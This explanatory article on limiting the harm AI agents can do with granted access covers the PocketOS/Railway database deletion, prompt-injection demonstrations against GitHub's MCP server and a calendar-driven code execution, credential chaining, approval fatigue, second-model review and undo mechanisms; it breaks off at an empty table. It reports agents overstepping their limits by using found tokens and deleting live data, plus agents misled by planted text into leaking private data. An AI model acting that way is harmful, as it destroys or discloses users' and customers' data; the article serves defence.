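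Crane contacted Railway publicly within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours after the deletion he still didn't know whether the company could recover the data. Railway later recovered it. Crane and Cooper both say the recovery took 30 minutes, but they count from when Cooper learned of the problem or when the two men got in touch, so the figure doesn't measure how long the disruption lasted. The starting point is also unclear, because Crane complains in his post that Cooper hadn't responded publicly but also quotes Cooper's reply to the first message.

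The accounts also differ on dates. Crane's post and the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page both date the deletion to 24 April, but Leib describes Sunday 26 April as the day after the deletion, which would make it 25 April. Leib also writes that Crane announced the recovery that Sunday, while Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces the message dated 27 April. Time zones could explain the difference in the announcement dates.

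The disagreement over the backups matters more. Crane quotes Railway's documentation as saying that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab says the request made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site. He says PocketOS got all its data back, and Tom's Hardware says the restoration was apparently complete. Neither Crane's account nor Abdelwahab's makes clear which copy Railway used. But Crane couldn't reach the recent copies himself, so PocketOS depended on Railway to find them.

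Railway's dashboard already let users undo a volume deletion for 48 hours, while its API deleted volumes immediately. Railway has now given the API the same 48-hour delay, known as soft deletion, and delays deleting the backups too. The company calls the route that the agent used a legacy endpoint, but Abdelwahab also writes that the API had always carried out authenticated requests in this way.

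The delay would have been more than long enough for Crane, who noticed the loss within minutes. It wouldn't help a business whose agent deleted a volume on Friday evening if nobody noticed until Monday.

Abdelwahab recommends that agents use Railway's MCP server, which issues short-lived tokens for the projects a user selects and leaves none on the disk. This is an improvement, but the server's fixed list of tools does not make it impossible for an agent to go rogue, contrary to Abdelwahab's claim. If PocketOS had installed the server but left the old token where it was, the agent could still have found and used it. PocketOS also needed to delete the token or keep the file containing it out of the agent's reach.

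In ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*, Aaron Rose of the security company Check Point said that an agent should have its own account, with only the rights it needs and a record of its actions. A separate account would distinguish the agent's mistakes from its user's in the service's logs.

### The worst outcome of five service grants

The purchasing grant uses ChatGPT Wallet. One cloud grant is a Railway project token for a test environment with no real customer data, and the other is an account token like the one at PocketOS. Each row applies when the agent has no other grant and only the user sees its answers.

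| Grant | What it allows | Worst if mistaken | Worst if misled | Worst if compromised | What can be recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read one private repository | Opening its code and history | The agent misreads the code and the user acts on bad advice | The agent persuades the user to install a malicious program | The attacker copies the code and uses any keys stored in it | The user can cancel the keys, but copied code stays copied |
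| Read a mailbox | Opening every message, including password-reset links | The agent gives the wrong date for a deadline and the user misses it | The agent gives the user an attacker's bank details for a real bill | The attacker copies the mailbox and uses reset links to enter other accounts | Most accounts, but no private messages |
| Buy with approval for each purchase | Preparing orders and paying after the user approves | The agent orders the wrong thing and the user approves it without checking | The agent chooses a fraudulent shop and the user approves | The attacker prepares an order for delivery elsewhere and the user approves | Often the money, through a card dispute, but not an address given to a fraudster |
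| Token for a test environment | Changing or deleting the test service | The agent deletes the test service | The agent deploys an attacker's program, which copies the test service's code and keys | The attacker does the same and runs up charges | The test service, if the user has its code elsewhere, and the keys, but nothing disclosed |
| Account token for a cloud host | Changing or deleting every project in the account | The agent deletes the live database | The agent deploys an attacker's program, which copies customer records and then deletes the live service | The attacker copies every project's data and keys, then deletes everything | Volumes, if someone notices within 48 hours, and data with a copy elsewhere, but nothing disclosed |

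## Several connections at once

The worst outcomes described so far assume an agent with one connection. Many users set up several, and together these can allow harm that none of them allows alone. Suppose an agent can read a folder of contracts and fetch web pages. Even if both tools work as their developers intended, text planted on a web page can lead the agent to open a contract and put passages from it into the address of the next page it requests, which sends them to whoever runs that site.

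Everything the agent reads enters the same context, so text from one connection can affect how the agent uses the others. The maintainers of Model Context Protocol wrote in March 2026 that risk is "a property of the session, not of any single server", where a session is a stretch of work during which the agent keeps the same context. Whether a tool that searches email is dangerous therefore depends on what else the agent can do in that session.

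### The lethal trifecta

An attacker can steal data by planting text only if the agent can access private data, reads content the attacker can influence, and can send data out. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, calls this combination the lethal trifecta.

People can easily grant one of these without noticing. A mailbox contains private data, but also untrusted content, because anyone can send email to it. Data can leave through a web request, an image that loads from the attacker's server, or a link that the user clicks.

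Willison wrote in June 2025 that an attacker could "easily" trick such an agent, but this is no longer true of the best models when the attack is known.

Many harms don't require all three properties. A misled agent can delete a database even if it can't send data out, and it can give its user an attacker's bank details without access to private data. An agent can also email a contract to the wrong client by mistake, with no attacker involved. An attacker who controls the agent's tool calls doesn't need to plant text, so access to private data and a way to send it out are enough.

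### Counting the combinations

The following example shows how quickly the three properties come together. A small company's agent could have any of five connections:

| Connection | Private data | Untrusted text | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project folder | Yes | No | No |
| Support database | Yes | Yes | No |
| Web fetching | No | Yes | Yes |
| Email sending | No | No | Yes |
| Networked terminal | Yes | Yes | Yes |

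Only the terminal has all three properties by itself. There are 26 ways to choose two or more of the five connections, and 23 of them have all three:

| Connections in the session | Possible combinations | Combinations with all three properties |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 7 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 |

Three pairs of connections each lack one part of the trifecta. The folder and the database cannot send data out, the folder and email sending bring in no untrusted text, and web fetching and email sending give no access to private data. Any three connections complete the trifecta.

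The terminal is part of 15 of the 23 combinations that have all three properties. Removing it would not solve the problem, because 8 of the 11 combinations of the other four connections also have all three, even though none of those connections does alone.

The count is for a setup in which the company's own staff wrote everything in the folder, the agent can only read the database, web fetching doesn't use the user's logins, and the agent can email anyone but can't read the replies. If the agent can also write to support tickets that customers see, as in the Supabase demonstration, the database has all three properties by itself and the count rises to 24 of 26. If the terminal has no network access, the count falls to 18. Every combination counts equally, however common it is in practice, so the count doesn't give the share of real sessions at risk.

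*Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025), a census of 12,230 tools on 1,360 public MCP servers, also suggests that the properties usually come from different servers. Tests confirmed 128 servers that bring in outside text, 155 that can read private data and 96 that can send data out, but only two that do all three. The true number is probably higher, because the tests confirmed only 1,062 of the 5,666 tools that had looked risky from their descriptions. When the researchers combined tools into ten chains for stealing data, nine worked.

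### The GitHub and calendar demonstrations

A single connection can complete the trifecta if it gives the agent access to both public and private places. In May 2025, the security company Invariant Labs showed this with GitHub's official MCP server. The test user had connected Claude Desktop to a GitHub account with one public repository and several private ones. Anyone can file an issue, such as a bug report, in a public repository, so the researchers filed one containing instructions for an agent.

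The user then asked the agent to look at the open issues. According to Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), the agent read the private repositories and opened a pull request on the public one that revealed the names of private projects, the user's salary and a plan to move abroad. Claude Desktop asks before each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose to always allow a tool and then stop watching.

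GitHub's server worked as intended, so Invariant Labs argued that GitHub couldn't fix the problem with a server patch alone. It mainly proposed limiting an agent to one repository per session, and also giving it access to fewer repositories in the first place. Invariant Labs sells software that enforces such rules, but the proposal is sound, because an agent that has read the public issues then can't open a private repository until it starts again with an empty context.

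GitHub later limited both the text that reaches an agent and the data an agent can leak. In August 2025, GitHub (2025) began blocking calls that would put a detected secret, such as a password or key, into a public repository. This wouldn't have stopped the leak of a salary, which looks like any other number. In December, GitHub added a lockdown mode that hides content in public repositories if it was written by people who aren't allowed to change the code. The server also strips out hidden text by default.

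Docker's *CVE 2026 48529* describes a flaw in lockdown mode. When several people shared a server, the mode could use the first person's identity and access to decide what to hide, so text that should have been hidden might reach another user's agent.

In its February 2026 calendar demonstration, the security company LayerX connected Claude Desktop to both a Google Calendar and a local tool that can run commands. A calendar event contained instructions to download a program and run it. When the user asked Claude to check the latest events and "take care of it", Claude ran the program. According to LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*, the local tool had no sandbox, so the program could read the user's files and stored credentials.

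LayerX gave the problem the maximum severity score of 10 and recommended against using MCP connectors on computers where security matters. Anthropic declined to change anything. It told Infosecurity Magazine that the problem arises only if the user has installed both tools and allowed them to run without permission prompts.

Anthropic is right that the user set this up. But the user approved the calendar and the command tool separately, without being told what the two could do together. LayerX's recommendation goes further than necessary. It could have advised people to run the command tool in a sandbox, or to require approval for commands once the agent has read the calendar.

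### How one connection leads to another

An agent's authority also grows when one connection exposes a credential for another system. The graph shows what an agent might reach from a project folder. Each arrow leads from the place that holds a credential to the system that credential opens.

```
project folder
 |
 +-- settings file with a login ------> support database
 |                                       |
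 |                                       +-- table of tokens --> payment service
 |
 +-- MCP configuration with a token --> mailbox

|

+-- reset links ------> other accounts
```

The user granted access to one folder, but from there the agent can reach the database, the payment service, the mailbox and every account whose password it can reset by email. PocketOS's agent, for example, found a token in an unrelated file that gave it access to a whole Railway account.

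To follow an arrow, the agent needs a tool that can use the credential. A file reader can open the settings file but can't log in to the database, whereas a terminal can do both. This limit no longer helps if an attacker gets the credential, because the attacker can log in from another computer. Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that can read social media posts, open files and send email. A planted post leads it to email its own MCP configuration file, which contains keys to other services, to the attacker.

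A table of grants doesn't show these chains, because it lists only the first step. To find them, the owner has to look for credentials everywhere the agent can read, then do the same in each system those credentials open. It's best to break a chain near its start. Removing the database login from the folder protects both the database and the payment service, while replacing the payment token protects only the payment service. If the login has to stay, the owner can replace it with one that can't read the table of tokens.

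### Data that spreads without an attacker

Agents also carry private data from one place to another in ordinary work. In *MCPHunt*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) placed fake passwords and keys in files, databases and web pages, then gave five models 147 tasks using eight MCP servers. No one tried to mislead the models. A program checked whether the exact text of a fake credential later appeared somewhere it didn't belong.

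Some tasks required the agent to copy everything, including the credentials. Others called for something like a summary or a script, so the agent could have left the credentials out. In those tasks, the models still included them in 11.5% (GPT-5.2) to 41.3% (MiniMax-M2.7) of runs.

In these tasks, how often an agent copied credentials depended more on the route the information took than on the model. GPT-5.4 copied them in 66.7% of runs that moved information from a web page to the user's computer, but in none that moved it between files. Li and colleagues suggest that a web page is harder to filter than a database, where an agent can leave out a whole column.

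These figures also count keys copied into a second file on the same computer, so they don't measure theft. But a report containing a key is dangerous if the user emails it to a client. Permissions for each tool wouldn't prevent this, because the task requires both reading the source and writing the report.

Detailed instructions about what to leave out reduced GPT-5.4's rate of copying credentials from 13.9% to 0.3%. They worked less well on MiniMax-M2.7, which still copied credentials in 26.9% of runs, down from 50.9%, although the MiniMax-M2.7 figures include tasks that required copying.

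An agent can also send private data to an outside party. *AgentRaft* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send an auditor the date and amount of a payment. The agent also sends the card number and security code. The researchers built four agents on GPT-5.1 and identified 608 chains of tools leading from a private source to an outside recipient. They tried five requests on each chain, and in 347 chains (57%) at least one request led the agent to send more than the task needed.

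The share was lower, at 38%, when counted by request. When an agent sent too much, 65% of the data fields it sent were unnecessary. The researchers wrote the requests to trigger particular chains and used invented personal data, so real users may see different rates. Three language models voted on which data was necessary, and the results agreed closely with a manual check. The paper describes its test environment as derived from 6,675 real tools, but the four agents had only 121 functions between them.

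### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the trifecta into a design rule. Without human supervision, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change state or communicate externally.

"Change state" means altering anything outside the agent, such as a file or a booking. The rule therefore covers a misled agent that deletes a live database, a case the trifecta leaves out. It would also have flagged the calendar set-up, because the agent read outside text, had access to the user's computer and could run programs there.

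Meta shows how an email assistant could drop any one of the three. It could read messages only from trusted senders, work in a test environment with no real data, or send messages only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. A travel assistant needs both web pages and the user's personal details, so it would ask before booking anything. It also wouldn't visit web addresses it had made up, because an agent can hide stolen data in an address.

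An agent can also change its pair of properties during a session. In Meta's example, an agent researches something on the internet, then permanently loses the ability to communicate externally before it opens internal systems. Planted text may still be in its context, but the agent can no longer send anything to the attacker. The agent could still mislead the user, or damage the internal systems if it can write to them.

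Meta doesn't present the rule as complete. The rule doesn't prevent mistakes or remove excessive privileges, and a user can approve a harmful action without reading it. It also counts an agent's properties without considering how much access each one involves, so access to one customer's address counts the same as access to a million medical records. Least privilege is still necessary to limit how much data each agent can access.

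### Tracking untrusted data through a session

The Rule of Two restricts an agent from the start, even if it never reads anything dangerous. A host can instead track what the agent has read and tighten the limits accordingly. This is a form of information-flow control, which security researchers developed long before language models.

*SPA* (2026) describes the basic version, in which each source has one label for how secret its data is and another for how far to trust it. When the agent reads something, its context takes on those labels, and a program checks each later tool call against them. For example, after an agent reads customers' support tickets, its context is both private and untrusted. The program then lets it email the support manager, who is allowed to see the tickets, but not a stranger. It can also stop the agent from deleting records, because untrusted text might have prompted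 the deletion.

The check works even if planted text has completely misled the model, because the model doesn't make the decision. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) applies it to every call that writes or shares data. Once the agent has read a private record, each such call must pass a check on its destination, and some also go through a separate check on their content.

Labels tend to build up. After an hour of ordinary work, an agent has probably read something private and something from a stranger, and a strict host would then block most of what it tries to do. *APPA* (2026) tries to solve this by offering the agent an approved way to continue instead of only stopping it. In tests, no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs, and agents scored between 64.2% and 91% for usefulness. Many users would probably turn the protection off if usefulness were at the lower end of that range.

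Another approach keeps untrusted text out of the agent's decisions. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes CaMeL, a system that separates the agent's plan from the data it handles. For example, a web page can supply a price for a report but can't determine which tool runs next. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) warns that such methods can slow an agent down considerably.

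Simple guards also miss a lot. Li and colleagues tested one that removed marked credentials whenever the agent wrote something. On the web-page route, it reduced the share of DeepSeek-V4-Flash runs that spread credentials from 79.5% to 51.3%, with no clear effect on task success. The trial had only 39 pairs of runs.

MCP doesn't yet have the labels that such systems need. A host can use `openWorldHint`, which marks tools that contact outside parties, as a rough sign that a tool may return untrusted text. In March 2026, GitHub and OpenAI staff had a draft proposal for labels covering trust and sensitivity.

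### When the work needs all three properties

One objection to these limits is that much useful work needs all three properties. An email assistant, for example, has to read messages from strangers, search the user's private mail and send replies. Roy Paz, who led LayerX's calendar research, told Infosecurity Magazine that people have to give AI tools deep access to sensitive data to get the productivity benefits.

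One safeguard is to divide the work between sessions. An agent with no private data could research suppliers on the web, and another with no web access could compare their prices with the company's budget. This works well if the first agent passes on only prices and dates, because a written summary can carry planted instructions. Cai and Wen (2026) warn in *Ghost in the Agent* that untrusted text can also influence an agent through paraphrases, earlier decisions and memories saved from previous sessions. A new session therefore gives a clean start only if the agent's memory is separate too.

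Another safeguard is to have a person approve the step that completes the chain. The email assistant would show the user the full message and its recipient before sending it. The user doesn't have to approve every search, so there are fewer prompts to read.

The host can also fix the destinations in advance. An assistant that can email only its user can't email the mailbox to an attacker. In the example with five connections, this restriction reduces the count only from 23 to 21, because web fetching and the terminal can still send data out. A fixed destination helps only if the attacker can't read what is sent there. In the GitHub demonstration, the agent sent the private data to the user's own repository, which was public.

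Willison notes that companies usually fix their own products by blocking the route through which data could leak, but they can't do this for users who combine tools from different sources. Those users have to check every tool in the session themselves.

Some jobs don't fit any of these replies. A sales assistant that answers new customers overnight can't know in advance who will write to it, and no one is awake to approve its messages. Meta concedes that its rule is hard to apply to background work like this, and is researching whether other AI systems could supervise it. The company running the assistant could instead reduce the private data it can open, following the rule that David C recommends. If the assistant can open only the price list and the order of the customer it is answering, it can't give away anyone else's data, even if it is misled.

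## Approval prompts, narrower grants and undo

An agent's owner can limit the worst damage it can do by having someone approve each risky action, removing the agent's ability to take such actions, or making them reversible. How well each safeguard works depends on why the agent is doing harm.

| Safeguard | Mistaken agent | Misled agent | Compromised agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval prompt | Helps if the user notices the error | Helps if the request looks wrong to the user | Fails if the attacker can send calls without going through the host |
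| Narrower grant | Prevents anything outside the grant | Prevents anything outside the grant | Prevents anything outside the grant, unless the attacker finds another credential |
| Undo | Helps if someone notices in time | Restores data, but can't take back a disclosure | Restores data only if the attacker can't destroy the copies |

### What an approval prompt leaves out

An approval prompt usually shows either a tool's name and the values the model filled in, or the text of a shell command. It is often hard to tell from a command's text what it will do. In an example in Zhong, Liao and colleagues' *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), Codex needed to replace one word in one file and asked permission to run a small script full of error checks. The prompt also included an option to stop asking about `sed -i`, a command that can edit any file the agent can access.

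The prompt also doesn't show the permissions of the server doing the work. A request to search a folder looks the same whether the server can open only that folder or the whole disk. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) describes a user who chooses "always allow" for a file search in a sales folder. The permission applies to the tool rather than the folder, so the agent can later search the home directory without a prompt. Tool annotations could supply a little of this context, but Model Context Protocol's maintainers wrote in March 2026 that no host displayed them in approval prompts.

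The approval prompt also doesn't show later effects, such as an edited start-up file running at the next login, or the risk of combining two calls that each look reasonable.

### How often people approve

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August 2026 post on auto mode. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Most commands are harmless and deserve approval, so these rates don't prove that users are careless. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which is more suggestive of carelessness with prompts, though they may reject a plan simply because they want something else.

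To test how closely people attend to approval prompts, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

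The testers weren't risking their own projects, so a developer working on a live system would probably check more carefully. Anthropic also published the result to explain why it was replacing these prompts. But the fall over a session is what you would expect from fatigue, and independent surveys also find that people often approve prompts without reading them closely.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. It found that 64% often approved at least one kind of action without close review. For reading secrets and other sensitive files, 21% often did so, and for using the internet or connected services, 36% did. Among developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, only slightly lower than the 67% among the rest.

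Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which they did because heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more requests. The answers are self-reported, and the sample wasn't meant to represent all developers.

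Anthropic's study of autonomy found that new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Some of them have probably stopped checking each step and started watching the work as a whole. This can catch an agent that is slowly going wrong, but PocketOS's agent deleted a database in nine seconds, too quickly for someone watching to stop it.

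#### People outside software

Most of this evidence concerns programmers. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people who don't work in software supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Of its 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions to help with a trip budget.

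People who were asked to approve each action blocked 60% of the overreach. When a model handled the actions it judged safe and referred the rest to the user, people blocked 54%. A third group first set their own rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, and blocked only 40%. They had mostly set the rules to "ask", but when the assistant asked, they approved two thirds of the overreach.

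Nobody could lose real money or data in this test, and some of the overreach was harmless. For example, 88% of the people who approved every action let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but allowing that call is hardly a sign of inattention. Yan also added people to the group with its own rules after random assignment had ended, which weakens the comparison with that group.

Yan's participants still blocked far more than Anthropic's testers did. The tests are too different for a strict comparison, but Yan's used at most 18 prompts, each describing an action in plain language. Prompts probably work better when they are few and state the consequence.

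Hosts can make fatigue worse by treating repeated approval as permission for future actions. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They recommend that hosts not treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, since the user may only be tired of being asked. They also suggest letting users say whether they are refusing one command or the whole approach. Otherwise, an agent may try to do the same thing another way after a refusal.

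### Approval by a second model

A host can have a second language model review risky calls instead of the user. Anthropic describes how this works in Claude Code's auto mode:

1. A filter scans what the agent reads and adds a warning if the text looks like planted instructions.
2. Before a risky call runs, the second model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations or the results of earlier calls, so neither can persuade it to approve.
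3. The second model makes a quick decision that leans towards blocking. If it would block the call, it considers the case again with more reasoning.
4. If it still blocks the call, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the host asks the user.

Anthropic tested this design on ordinary calls by its own staff, on real cases where an agent had gone too far, and on invented attempts to send data out:

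| Test | Error | Quick decision only | After reconsidering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary calls | Wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases of overreach | Missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 invented attempts to send data out | Missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Reconsidering removes most of the needless blocks but lets more harmful calls through. The miss rate for overreach is based on only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the second model identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" (pull request) as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

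In the study with paid testers, the second model blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers blocked only six that the model had allowed, and both allowed another 110. This is strong evidence that a second model is better than a tired person at blocking obviously dangerous commands.

Auto mode may do much worse when the danger depends on what the user meant. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an independent test with 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios, in which auto mode missed 81% of the risky actions. Many never reached the second model because the agent made them by editing project files, which auto mode allows without review. The scenarios were chosen to be difficult, so 81% isn't the miss rate for everyday work, but it shows how much the measured rate depends on the test.

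Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose the mode themselves and may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

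A second model that reviews an agent's calls helps most against planted instructions when the agent is easily misled. In tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, automatic review cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex from 19.03% to 5.83%. Only 0.09% of attacks on Anthropic's newest models succeeded without review, and none succeeded with it. The second model can't review calls that an attacker sends without going through the host.

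### Why few people choose read-only access

A narrower grant limits an agent without anyone having to pay attention, but people often don't use one even when it's easy to set up. Only about 17% of users turn on the read-only mode of GitHub's MCP server.

Model Context Protocol's March post gives this figure but doesn't explain why it is so low. One likely reason is that users have to turn the mode on. Other products start with broad access too. Aerospike's *MCP access profiles* describes a database tool that gives agents all 23 of its functions by default and 11 under its read-only profile.

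Many people also connect an agent to GitHub so that it can open issues and pull requests. Read-only mode blocks all writes, so an agent that needs to post even one comment can't use it. An agent with write access reads just as well, so a user who leaves read-only mode off notices no difference until the agent makes a change it shouldn't.

The 17% figure also leaves out people who restrict access in other ways, such as with a read-only token. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 53% of developers said they restricted what their agents could access.

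Read-only mode would have stopped the leak in Invariant Labs' GitHub demonstration, because the agent couldn't have opened the pull request that published the private data. But an agent with a terminal may be able to bypass read-only mode if its token still allows writing. Aerospike calls its own profile "a convenience guardrail, not a security boundary" and tells users to restrict the database account as well.

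### Permissions derived from the task

A fixed set of permissions has to cover every task the user might give an agent, so researchers have tried to work out a narrower set for each task. Many test their systems on AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark in which agents handle banking, travel, team chat and office work while some of the text they read contains planted instructions.

#### Progent

In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes the permissions and an ordinary program enforces them, for example when a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice.

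1. The language model writes rules that allow only a search for that email.
2. The program checks every tool call against the rules and refuses anything they don't cover.
3. The to-do list asks for a summary of recent emails, posted on Slack. The model proposes rules that allow the agent to read those emails and post the summary.
4. A logic solver, which can prove whether one set of rules allows more than another, finds that the new rules add access. They therefore need approval. Changes that only tighten the rules, such as naming the one person who may receive the Slack message, take effect at once.
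5. One of the recent emails tells the agent to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Even if this fools the model into proposing a rule for sending email, that rule also needs approval.

On AgentDojo, Progent reduced successful attacks on a GPT-4o agent from 39.9% to 1.0%, and only 6% of the rule changes needed approval. The main test approved all of those changes automatically to imitate a careless user, so the 1.0% mostly measures how well the model wrote the rules, rather than how well the approval step works. No attacks succeeded when a person reviewed every expansion of the agent's permissions, but a user who approves 97% of requests might let some through.

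#### AgentCap

In *AgentCap* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026), a developer writes the rules in advance for each kind of work. In the paper's banking example, the agent has to check the balance before it can send money. The recipient also has to appear in text the developer has chosen to trust, such as the user's request, and not only in a document the agent has read.

If a call passes these checks, AgentCap issues a token that covers one payment and expires after 30 seconds. A separate program checks the token before forwarding the call. Each refused call lowers the agent's trust score, and after three refusals in a row AgentCap withdraws all the agent's permissions.

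| System and agent model | Successful attacks without the system | Successful attacks with it | Change in tasks completed when there was no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent, GPT-4o | 39.9% | 1.0% | Little change |
| AgentCap, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | Down 3.1 points |
| AgentCap, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | Down 7.2 points |

The two papers disagree about how much Progent interferes with ordinary tasks. In Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's own tests, the GPT-4o agent completed 68% of these tasks with Progent and about 81% with no protection. They found that Progent's rules often allowed only the values the model had expected, and so blocked legitimate calls. Progent is a rival to their system, AgentCap, whose rules they wrote from the benchmark's own task descriptions. A developer who doesn't know what users will ask for would probably write rules that block more legitimate work.

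#### MiniScope and the smallest set of permissions

MiniScope, a 2025 system, uses the OAuth scopes that online services already offer. It looks up which scopes would allow the calls in the agent's plan, chooses the set with the lowest score under a fixed scoring system, and asks the user to approve it. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that services such as Google often accept any one of several scopes for the same call, so there may be two smallest sets, each allowing something the other doesn't. MiniScope's choice then depends on how the developer scored the scopes.

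Having a model choose the permissions directly also has problems. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) cites research in which leading models left out permissions the task needed and granted sensitive ones it didn't use.

#### What narrow permissions cost

Stricter rules can make an agent much less useful. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tested a GPT-4o agent on the AgentDojo benchmark. The agent completed 83.7% of ordinary tasks when its only defence was a repeated reminder of the user's request, 62.5% under rules based on where each piece of data came from, and 33.2% under a stricter policy that tracked the flow of information.

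A limit can also block legitimate work without stopping any attacks. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested two current models on a small set of AgentDojo's banking tasks, and both resisted every attack even without a payee list. A strict list of allowed payees cut the share of ordinary tasks they completed from 100% to 80%, because it blocked a legitimate first payment to someone new. AgentCap's much higher attack rate for GPT-5.4 may be partly because the model ran with its reasoning switched off. The payee list would still help if an attacker found an attack that worked on these models, or took over the agent.

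#### What narrow permissions still allow

*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) tested an agent with the same context, including the planted instructions, under a broad grant and under one limited to the task. The attack success rate was 58 percentage points lower with the limited grant. The 95% interval is wide, from 25 to 92 points, because the test covered only a few tasks.

Attacks that get past permission limits tend to resemble the task the user requested. *Bounded Agents* (2026) simulated a fully compromised model on AgentDojo. In 14 of the 18 attacks that got past its limits, the attacker used the same kind of action that the task required, such as changing a scheduled payment when the user had asked for a change to one. *NOMOS* (2026) turned written policies into checks on tool calls and found similar gaps. Attackers couldn't send money to a new account, but they could divert a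 payment to someone the user already paid. On one model, deletions that an attacker had ordered also went through.

### Undo

Actions that a task requires may still be tolerable if someone can reverse them, but too often nobody can. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Where a report made clear whether recovery was possible, 40% of the losses were at least partly permanent, 29% took substantial effort to repair and 31% were easy to fix. People are more likely to report a serious loss than a file they quickly restored, so the permanent share is probably lower in ordinary use.

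Soft deletion, which Railway now uses, keeps deleted items for a while before erasing them. It protects data only if the agent can't erase them sooner, so permission to erase items permanently should belong to a different login.

Separate backups also protect against overwriting, which soft deletion often doesn't cover. The agent's credentials must not allow it to change or delete the backups. The owner needs copies of different ages, in case the recent ones contain an unnoticed error.

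A spending cap limits how much an agent can spend before someone checks, but it doesn't recover money already spent. With a cap of £50 a day, an agent that goes wrong on Friday can spend £150 by the end of Sunday. The bank or service provider should enforce the cap, since a compromised agent could raise a cap kept in its own settings.

A mail service with delayed sending holds each message so that the account owner can cancel it. A 30-minute delay is useful in the middle of a working day, but a harmful message written at night will probably go out before the owner sees it.

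#### Undo for a whole session

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, an experimental file system for coding agents. It holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them, and after each command it shows the agent which files have changed. The agent can then return to an earlier state to undo its changes and try something else.

YoloFS was tested on 11 tasks in which a routine command, such as one that checks code for errors, also deleted or overwrote files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code avoided the damage in only one task. With YoloFS, it detected and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, it accepted the changes as normal. For example, it treated the deletion of source code as an intended part of a script for publishing a program.

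YoloFS still held those changes for the user to reject, but the user would have had to spot them in the final review. That was easy in the test projects, which had at most 41 lines of code. In a real project with hundreds of changed files, a tired user could approve the deletion as easily as they could approve a permission prompt.

Undo can also reduce the number of prompts, because a host doesn't need to ask before an action the user can reverse. On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code needed an average of 0.4 user decisions per task with YoloFS and 0.9 without it, and completed nearly all the tasks either way. Salerno and colleagues recommend that hosts make clear which actions users can reverse.

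#### Why disclosure is different

YoloFS still requires the user's approval before an agent reads private files, because no file system can undo a disclosure. Delaying an outgoing message leaves time to cancel it, but doesn't help once a stranger has received it. Narrow grants therefore matter more for private data than for data the owner only fears losing.

### One grant under all three safeguards

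Suppose a bookkeeper uses an agent to send reminders about unpaid invoices. The agent's token lets it read, send and permanently delete anything in a mailbox of 20,000 messages, of which 600 concern invoices. The bookkeeper could add any of these safeguards:

- **Approval:** the host asks before the agent sends or deletes a message.
- **Narrower grant:** a server on another computer holds the mailbox token. It lets the agent read the 600 invoice messages and request a reminder for an invoice. The server writes the reminder and sends it to the customer's address on file.
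- **Undo:** the mail service keeps deleted messages for 30 days, holds outgoing ones for an hour, and lets only an administrator change these settings.

The table shows the worst that could still happen if the agent has no other access.

| Safeguards | Mistaken agent | Misled agent | Compromised agent |
|---|---|---|---|
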